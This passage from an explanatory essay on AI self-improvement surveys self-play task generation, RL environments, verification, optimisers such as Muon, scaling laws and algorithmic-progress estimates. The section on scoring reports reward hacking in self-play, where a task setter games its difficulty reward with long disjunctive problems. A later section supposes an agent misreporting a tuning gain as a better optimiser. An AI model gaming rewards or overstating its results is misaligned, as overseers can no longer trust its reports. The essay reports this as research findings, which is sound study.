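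4. A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for setting the task depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles, and the loop begins again.

When the model has to write a program, it gets only half of the examples. The other half test the program, so one that merely lists the known answers will fail.

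Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder this way, and its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems people had collected scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with the improvement rising from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, because all the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

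### Why self-play levels off

Python can't check the answers to most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model supply the answers too. One copy of the model, the Challenger, invents mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agree, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard.

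Qwen3-4B gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests in three rounds, after which its performance fell. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round. One likely reason is that the labels got worse. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the share of correct labels in R-Zero dropped from 79% to 63%, so more than a third of the questions ended up rewarding a wrong answer. Part of the drop comes from the design, because the Challenger gets more reward for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

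Other systems show the same decline. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% in five rounds when a model invented questions freely, and its test scores peaked in round three. A version that recorded why the solver made mistakes, and used that record to set questions, improved until round five and then declined too. *AERO* (2026) reports that majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the last of five rounds, judged against a stronger model's answers. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) found that label accuracy rose over three rounds. But its model labelled an existing collection of problems, starting with those it found easier, so its mistakes could not change the questions.

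SPICE gets its answers from documents. The Challenger reads a passage and uses it to write a question and answer, and the Reasoner has to answer the question without seeing the passage. For example, from a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, the Challenger first wrote a question about the Moon's diameter. Later in training, it used the passage to write a question about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses, which asked the Reasoner to work out the distance to the planet's star. Liu and colleagues ran all the methods in the table themselves and averaged the scores over eleven tests.

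| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-weight model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

When Liu and colleagues removed the documents from SPICE, the smaller model scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents in the same experiment. The reward for setting tasks mattered about as much. SPICE gives the highest reward to questions that the Reasoner answers correctly half the time. Switching to the Absolute Zero formula, which favours questions that the model rarely gets right, lowered the score from 44.9 to 40.7. The training method learns from differences between attempts. If s is the share of attempts that are correct, their variance is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when half succeed but only 0.11 when one in eight does.

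SPICE still depends on raw documents written by people, though it does not need prepared questions. Its lead over Absolute Zero fell from 4.2 points with the smaller model to 2.2 with the larger one.

### Keeping the tasks useful

Formal mathematics removes the problem of wrong labels, so researchers can use it to study what else goes wrong in a long self-play run. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One copy of the model tries to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems. For each unsolved problem, a second copy, the task setter, writes an easier, related one, and a third, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the new problem is. The task setter's reward is that score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

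With self-play, the predicted ceiling on the share of problems solved was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. After about 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion weights, but the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and the large one only four. Stronger evidence for self-play is that it solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning alone never solved, although it also had twice as many attempts.

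The task setter had to keep learning, and it needed unsolved problems to aim at. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the setter, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter could write, and fewer of the new problems were useful. When they stopped showing the setter the unsolved problems and rewarded it only for difficulty, it wrote many hard problems, but the solver did no better on the fixed set than with reinforcement learning alone.

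A success rate can show whether a task is learnable, but not whether it is novel. Hughes and colleagues require both for open-endedness. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) uses the term "diversity illusion" for tasks that look different but repeat the same content. For example, a hundred word problems about trains, taps and house painters may all require the same rate calculation. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that self-made tasks stopped developing early in training and that standard diversity measures failed to detect this.

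*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) compared 300 self-made optimisation problems with 300 from an existing training set and found the self-made ones less repetitive. But the measure counted shared words and pairs of words, so it could treat problems as different when only their wording differed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in models' answers. Training after pretraining narrowed the range of meanings, while the variety of words stayed the same or increased.

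### Building RL environments

Absolute Zero's environment took almost no work to build, because a Python interpreter can both run a task and check the answer. Most other tasks need an environment that somebody has to build, with a starting situation, tools for the model, an instruction, a scoring program and a way to reset everything between attempts. For a programming task, an engineer can take a bug that a real project has fixed, restore the faulty version and use the project's tests for scoring. She then has to confirm that the known fix passes, that doing nothing fails, and that the current model succeeds some of the time. An office task is harder to build because it may require working copies of an email program, a calendar and a customer database with believable records.

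The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and spends eight hours on each task, 10,000 tasks cost roughly $8 million. If a model then attempts each task 500 times during training, at a million tokens per attempt and $1 per million tokens, computing adds $5 million. For longer tasks that need ten million tokens per attempt, it adds $50 million, so saving money by writing weak tests would make little sense.

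A model could build environments itself, but this requires much more than writing a question. Bailey and colleagues point out that in Lean, the task setter only has to state a problem, because the proof checker scores the proofs. To train a robot, the task setter would have to produce a goal, a simulated world and a way to recognise success.

The value of an environment also depends on how far the skills it teaches carry over to other work. Liu and colleagues measured this transfer directly by training Qwen3-4B on questions from different collections of documents. The scores before training are averages of the individual test results they report.

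| Documents | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Mathematical | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Mathematical documents raised the mathematics score by 13.1 points, compared with 4.1 for general documents. General documents raised the other score by 9.1 points, compared with 1.9 for mathematical documents. Some skill transferred, but the gains were far smaller than those from direct training.

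Absolute Zero seems to show stronger transfer. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved by 15.2 points in mathematics although all its self-made tasks involved code, while models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65. But Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.4 points from the same method, so the training may have brought out mathematical ability that Qwen had already acquired in pretraining. All these tests use short problems with definite answers, so they give little evidence about transfer to work that takes days.

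### When checking is easier than solving

Hopes for self-made data rest largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. This is truer of some kinds of work than others.

A formal proof is close to the ideal case. Finding one may take years, but a computer can check it in seconds or minutes. But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean. Before training, they removed about a third of them, which GPT-5 mini had judged impossible to prove because of translation errors, leaving 3,323.

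With a program, the reliability of the check depends on how often the model succeeds. Imagine a test suite that accepts every correct program but also accepts 2% of wrong ones. If half of the model's programs are correct, then 98% of those that pass are correct. On a harder task where only 1% are correct, the share is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 34%,

so the same tests now approve about twice as many wrong programs as correct ones.

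A long research project is harder to check than a program. A reviewer can read the final report in an afternoon and may notice a faulty argument, but she might have to repeat the experiments to discover that the data were wrong. Some steps, such as the statistics or the code, are easier to check, but a project can pass all these checks and still address an unimportant question.

An essay can't be checked against a correct answer. Readers can usually compare two essays more easily than they can write one, but they often disagree about which is better. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a measure of success, the task setter can't match tasks to the solver's ability, so its tasks may swing between trivial and far too difficult. It also tends to choose tidy, familiar tasks over rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

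### Scoring that keeps up with the system

These difficulties lead to the evaluation problem, which is that scoring has to improve as fast as the system it scores. The test suite that accepts 2% of wrong programs is good enough while half of the programs are correct. If only 1% were correct, it would have to accept no more than 0.02% of wrong programs to be equally reliable. A system that keeps moving on to harder tasks will outgrow any fixed set of tests in this way.

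One response is to train the scorer along with the system. *J-Zero* (2026) does this by developing a task setter, a solver and a judge together. But a judge and a solver from the same model may come to share mistakes. They would then agree more often without the answers getting better, as can happen with majority votes. Bailey and colleagues kept their Guide frozen but doubt that this will be enough for the hardest problems, since what makes a problem useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on which self-made problems led to a solution of the original one.

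They also note that people learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their answers imperfectly. Perfect scoring may therefore be unnecessary, especially if the errors are random and partly cancel out. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. In self-play, both the task setter and the solver can do this.

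Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the Guide's score from the reward. After about 4 million attempts, the task setter began producing many more problems that the solver could sometimes solve. More than 80% of these problems required a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the new problems' conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The task setter earned a high reward for their difficulty, but they did little to help the solver with the original set. The predicted ceiling was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point difference is modest, given that Bailey and colleagues treat any difference below 1.1 points with caution.

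The Guide also depended on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues looked through problems from a long trial run, identified their flaws and wrote instructions for the Guide to give problems with those flaws lower scores. If a task setter later found another way to earn easy rewards, somebody would have to notice it and revise the instructions.

A better reward may not be enough to keep such a loop stable. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and filters on tasks in which a model predicts a program's output. Without a filter on which self-made tasks entered training, the models collapsed under every reward and did not recover. Giving the task setter access to the true answers even sped up the collapse when the solver's reward came from its own judgement. The same thing happened in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, so the quirks of Python can't explain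 it.

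## Optimisers, scaling laws and the falling cost of pretraining

Even with good data, training an AI system is expensive. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining made up more than 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024. That share is probably lower for newer models, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning, but they still start from an expensive pretraining run.

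"Better optimisation" of a pretraining run can mean reaching a lower loss in the same number of steps, reaching the same ability with less compute, or keeping training stable at a size where it used to fail. One of these improvements doesn't necessarily bring the others. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the optimiser Muon with the more common AdamW on diffusion models (the kind that generate images and video) with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. After the same number of steps, the models trained with Muon had a lower loss at every size. But a Muon step takes longer, and for part of training AdamW reached the same loss in less time.

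### From gradient descent to Muon

Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its latest gradient. That gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so it is noisy, and it may point one way at one step and the opposite way at the next. Momentum smooths this out by averaging recent gradients g:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηmₜ

With β₁ = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. Gradients that alternate between +1 and −1 almost cancel, while gradients that stay at +1 soon produce a full step.

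Momentum still applies one learning rate to every weight. If one weight has gradients of about 1 and another has gradients of about 0.001, a rate that suits the first barely moves the second. Adam also averages the squared gradients and divides by the square root of that average:

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηmₜ/(√vₜ + ε) − ηλwₜ

Both weights now take steps of about η. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the full version also corrects for the averages starting at zero. The last term is weight decay, and Adam with this term is AdamW.

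Adam treats the weights of a layer as a list of separate numbers. But most layers are matrices that turn an input vector into an output vector, and Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, makes use of that. Any matrix M factors into PΣQᵀ. Q holds perpendicular directions in the input, P holds the matching directions in the output, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each pair. Muon takes the momentum matrix and sets every singular value to 1:

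M = PΣQᵀ → PQᵀ

This makes the update orthogonal. Suppose the first gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It multiplies the input (1, 1) by 4 and the input (1, −1) by 2. Adam's first step divides each entry by its absolute value, so its update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying that by (1, −1) gives zero, so Adam's step doesn't change the layer's response to that input. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and changes the response to both inputs equally.

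In real training, a few directions tend to dominate the momentum, and Muon strengthens the others. This helps only if the weak directions carry some signal as well as noise, and *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) suggests that they do. With Muon, more directions contributed to the fall in loss, and the total fall was larger even though each direction contributed less.

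Computing P and Q exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates PQᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The program scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each round keeps the directions and turns every singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a value of 0.45 becomes 0.63, then 0.82, 0.95 and 1.00. Muon normally runs five rounds with constants that raise small values faster, so that even these end up close to 1, though not exactly 1.

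With good software, Muon adds less than 10% to the computing needed per step, and it stores one running average instead of Adam's two. It suits only the matrices inside the network, so in a typical set-up, such as that of *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), AdamW still handles the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer.

### Muon in large models

The best-known large model trained with Muon is Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. In trial runs, Moonshot found that some attention scores, the products of queries and keys, grew past 1,000. At that size attention puts nearly all its weight on a single token, and training can break down. Moonshot's version of the optimiser, MuonClip, checks the largest score S in each attention head. If S exceeds a limit τ, set at 100, it multiplies the weights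 that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by

√(τ/S)

For a score of 400, this factor is ½, so queries and keys both halve and their product falls to 100. Moonshot reported that it trained Kimi K2 with this clipping on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Clipping made a very large run with Muon practical, though it wouldn't make a small model learn any faster.

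*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., December 2025) still described AdamW as dominant, including for leading language models. Muon has since become a common choice in published work on large models. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) uses it for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Muon's updates are nearly orthogonal matrices, whose entries get smaller as the matrix grows, so the paper's method multiplies each update by 0.2 × √(the matrix's longer side). In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the entries are typically about 1/64 in size, and the multiplier brings them to about 0.2, close to the size of AdamW's. Engineers can then reuse the learning rate they tuned for AdamW. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't say which optimisers they use, so it is unclear how many of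 the strongest models of 2026 were trained with Muon.

### How much faster the new optimisers are

Researchers often claim that their new optimisers train models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Several used a recipe copied from GPT-3, and changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

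Wen and colleagues therefore tuned eleven optimisers with equal care. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per weight. For each optimiser, they varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no further change helped. After doing this for six combinations of model and data size, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. They used a formula to predict the settings for the largest model. A full search with AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

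To express a lower loss as a speed-up, they fitted AdamW's loss to the number of training tokens, L(D) = αD^(−B) + β, and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser:

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs / tokens the other optimiser used

No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, such as Muon, treat weights as matrices, but their speedup shrank from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, their lower loss no longer led to better test results. AdamW's largest model averaged 67.2% on ten tests and Muon's 67.0%. A projection from a fitted curve put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. The loss curves also crossed late in training, as the learning rate fell, so stopping the runs early could have led a researcher to pick the wrong optimiser.

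Later work suggests that the lead shrank at least partly because of poorly scaled settings. Qiu and colleagues derived how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider. With these rules, Muon and two related optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With incorrect scaling, the lead disappeared. They also object to matching AdamW's update size, because this makes the step for a square matrix grow with the square root of the width, whereas their theory keeps it the same at every width.

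Such details matter because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, lowering it by 2% takes about 2%/0.05 = 40% more compute. A slightly wrong setting can therefore hide an optimiser's whole advantage or create a false one.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trace the problem to weight decay. Modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so doubling every weight in a matrix changes little, and what counts is the matrix's direction. A step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay thus controls the speed of turning indirectly, by controlling the matrix's size. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size at R:

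W ← R × normalise(W − ηR × normalise(u))

Here u is the update from Muon or Adam, and "normalise" divides a matrix by its overall length. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. The best learning rate changed by a factor of 1.4 as models became wider or deeper, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary versions. At 8 billion weights, the loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though both runs used hand-picked settings.

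Careful comparisons put the speed-up between 1.1 and 1.4 times, though few of them test models with more than about a billion weights. A speed-up of 1.3 times would cut the cost of a training run by 23%, which is a lot of money for a leading laboratory but only a small part of the fall in costs over the past decade.

### What scaling laws can forecast

With the constants that DeepMind fitted in 2022, the scaling law from the section on human data becomes

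L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion weights (N) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. With ten times as many operations, split evenly between a larger model and more text, the predicted loss is 1.86.

Forecasts from scaling laws can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Genewein and colleagues agree that scaling laws predict well over a limited range, but note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

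In one costly failure, OpenAI's 2020 scaling law fitted its own data well but was a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and data for larger models. Under that law, the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, while under DeepMind's later law it grows as about C^0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, OpenAI's law implies a model 155 times as large trained on only 6.5 times as much text, whereas DeepMind's implies increasing both about 32 times. Later researchers attributed OpenAI's result to experiments that were too small, a parameter count that left out the embedding weights, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

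Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. If a model's reliability at each step of a ten-step task rises from 70% to 90%, its chance of getting every step right jumps from 3% to 35%. A steady fall in loss can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability, and nobody can predict the reliability of each step from the loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a rare skill hardly affects it. Comparing losses also doesn't show which of two datasets is better, because some text is easier to predict.

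### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is a broader measure than any optimiser's speed-up. It is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given ability, so it triples if next year's methods need a third of the compute. The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects later estimates and adds its own guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate.

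| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| A 2025 paper by Ho and others | 6 times | 2–50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2–50 | All training |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60 times | 2–200 | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

Over five years, a gain of 3 times a year compounds to 243 times, and a gain of 16 times a year compounds to about a million times.

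Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI tracks how fast developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing ability. A developer who is catching up can train on the output of a more advanced model, which takes much less compute than reaching that ability first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied with 3% of the compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. A system at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the highest estimates are a poor guide to how fast it could improve itself. Copying may not explain all the rapid gains, though, because Epoch AI notes that some studies still found them after trying to exclude distilled models.

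Data is also scarce because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so some estimates are based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results by using more data, but they usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

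*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. This figure is for a small model and a loss that people have been trying to reach quickly for years. It is lower than Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

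Much of this progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing model designs with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest model design by a factor of 3.7.

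That budget is tiny, and Patel and Han think the result may not hold for leading models. A small model can store only a little of what it is trained on, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. They also think the main achievement of model research was to make larger runs possible, which a comparison at a fixed small size doesn't measure. For example, Moonshot's clipping of attention scores would have shown almost no benefit in their test.

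### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by removing modern components from small Transformers and measuring how much extra compute the models then needed. Removing most components increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate gains should have made a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding estimates for untested factors, such as better data, raised the total gain to about 76 times, still nearly 300 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

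They argue that most of the gap comes from improvements whose benefits grow with scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. Extrapolating these trends to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated a gain of 352 times from the move to Transformers, 3.7 times from DeepMind's new balance between model size and data, and 2.6 times from everything else. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

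A little algebra shows why scale matters so much. Take only the part of the loss that training can remove, and suppose that it falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, where q is larger than p. At equal loss, the compute saved by the new method grows as

saving ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p/q = ¾, then 10,000 times as much compute makes the saving 10 times larger. A method that is half as efficient as the old one in a small experiment would be five times as efficient in the large run, so a laboratory that judged it by the small experiment would wrongly reject it. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

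The size of this effect is uncertain because the largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers several powers of ten in compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the Transformer, compared with 72% in the Gundlach study, and Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements.

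If the argument is right, however, the usual estimates can't be projected onto a system whose compute has stopped growing. In a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built to the same design, each is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that measure there is no progress from one model to the next. Compared with an LSTM, efficiency rises by about 63% a year, but only because the models keep getting bigger. A self-improving system would lose this growth once its supply of new chips ended.

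### Letting AI look for better recipes

Automated search has already produced an optimiser that people use. Google researchers published Lion in 2023 after a program searched through possible update rules. Its rule is very simple, as it keeps one average of past gradients and uses only the sign of each number:

w ← w − η × sign(β₂m + (1 − β₂)g)

The search found an optimiser, Lion, that saves memory but did not train models faster than AdamW, though it was supposed to outperform Adam on many tasks. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Lion roughly matched AdamW. It was at worst about 5% slower, and it fell further behind as models grew.

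The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is now a quick test of such ideas. Entrants train a small model to a validation loss of 3.28, about that of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes a year later, and Muon first became known through the contest. Unlike the training-code test in which Anthropic's model achieved a 52-fold speed-up, the speedrun has a record of successive human improvements that an agent can try to match.

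Researchers, mostly at Meta, turned 19 of these records into a benchmark in 2025. An agent gets the code for one record and has to reach the speed of the next. If the old record is ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent that reaches nine has recovered half of the improvement. The reasoning models of the time had trouble even with detailed descriptions of the required change. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do today.

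Another track of the contest fixes the model and the data and counts only training steps, which makes it a purer test of the optimiser. In the logs that Wen and colleagues compare, a single AdamW run reached the target in 5,625 steps, tuned Muon in 3,325, and a newer optimiser combined with Hyperball in 3,125. Muon's 1.7-fold advantage over AdamW is larger than any in the careful 2025 study, probably because entrants spent more effort tuning Muon. An agent working on this track could also tune unevenly and report a better optimiser when it had only found better settings.

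Automated researchers may be better suited to choosing data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements in pretraining data look like things an AI could find by training small models on different selections of text and comparing them. The worry, again, is that the results may not hold at larger scale, since strict filtering helps small models most and leaves less text for large ones.

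A system limited to small experiments can partly get around this by measuring how a gain changes with size. If it tests a method at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, with an error of 10% in each measurement, and extends the trend to 10²³, the forecast will have an error of about 40%, provided the trend stays straight. That is accurate enough to identify an improvement as large as the Transformer, but not to distinguish an optimiser 1.3 times as fast as AdamW from one 1.1 times as fast. This method can also miss faults like the one in Kimi's attention scores, which may not affect the loss until the model is large.

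## Reinforcement learning over long tasks and long lifetimes

During pretraining, a model gets a training signal from every token, but reinforcement learning (RL) gives it much less guidance. A coding agent may work for hours, write several hundred thousand tokens and receive a single score at the end. A self-improving system would still need RL for tasks that nobody has solved, since there are no worked solutions to copy. It would also have to keep learning long after an ordinary training run stops, and neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn.

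### The policy gradient

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its next action, and a language model's actions are tokens. Suppose the model writes answer y to problem x and earns the reward R(y). The policy gradient, which gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the average reward J, is

∇J = average over x and y of [ R(y) × Σₜ ∇ ln p(yₜ | x, y so far) ]

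The term ∇ ln p is the change in the weights that makes token yₜ more likely. The model makes many attempts, and training makes every token of an attempt more likely in proportion to that attempt's reward. The formula doesn't depend on how the scorer works, so the scorer can be a test suite or a proof checker.

Most methods subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the model could already expect, from R(y). Attempts that score above the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the model's updates without changing their average direction, for the same reason that a model learns nothing on average from its own unfiltered output.

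Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024, takes the baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO also limits how far one batch can change the model. It tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and stops reinforcing the token once that ratio leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

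### One score for thousands of steps

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds the right file at step 40, wastes the next 200 steps and then fixes the bug, training reinforces the wasted steps as strongly as the useful ones. Working out which steps contributed to the score is called credit assignment.

In a simple case, the number of attempts needed to learn a task grows in proportion to the task's length. Suppose each attempt involves 1,000 choices, each between two equally likely options, and only one of those choices decides whether the attempt succeeds. Averaged over n attempts, the update has a useful part of size 1, from the decisive choice, and a random part of size √(999/n), from the others. The random part shrinks to the size of the useful part after about 1,000 attempts. With ten choices, this takes only about ten attempts. A task ten times as long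 therefore needs about ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long, so the total computation grows a hundredfold.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that giving every step equal credit systematically rewards and blames the wrong steps. Credit is especially hard to assign for writing a note, because the note's value depends on whichever later step uses it, and that step might come days later in a different task. Research has mostly dealt with much shorter attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, found that researchers had tested credit-assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, whereas agents that repair real software often take 50 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

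### How much a score can teach

If attempts succeed with probability p, the information in a pass-or-fail score is, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail score provides at most 1 bit of information, when the probability of success p is ½. When one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the score provides only 0.08 bits on average, because most attempts fail and those failures were almost certain anyway. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the model has to write more than a million tokens for each bit of information from the reward. Ordinary text seems to provide far more. For a model with a loss of 1.94, like the one in the scaling-law example, each new token carries 2.8 bits on average.

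But most of those 2.8 bits are useless. In DeepMind's scaling law, 1.69 of the 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) would remain however long the model trained, because nothing in the earlier text determines, say, which of two synonyms an author picked. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about worked solutions. The tokens that matter in a solution aren't marked, so a model learning from it by supervised fine-tuning has to absorb the writer's style along with the method. In RL, features unrelated to success appear in both good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel over many attempts.

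They tested this by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics while letting only 13 numbers change, which control the strength of fixed random adjustments throughout the network. RL raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% for RL and 84% for supervised fine-tuning.

The 13 numbers take up 208 bits. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, could supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, so information was not the limit. But 208 bits can hardly contain a method for solving word problems, so training probably brought out an ability the model already had. Some of the gain may even be due to format, since Morris and colleagues also report measurements in which the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same test. A bit of relevant information can clearly help a lot when it selects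 among existing abilities, but we can't learn from this experiment how many bits it takes to build a new one.

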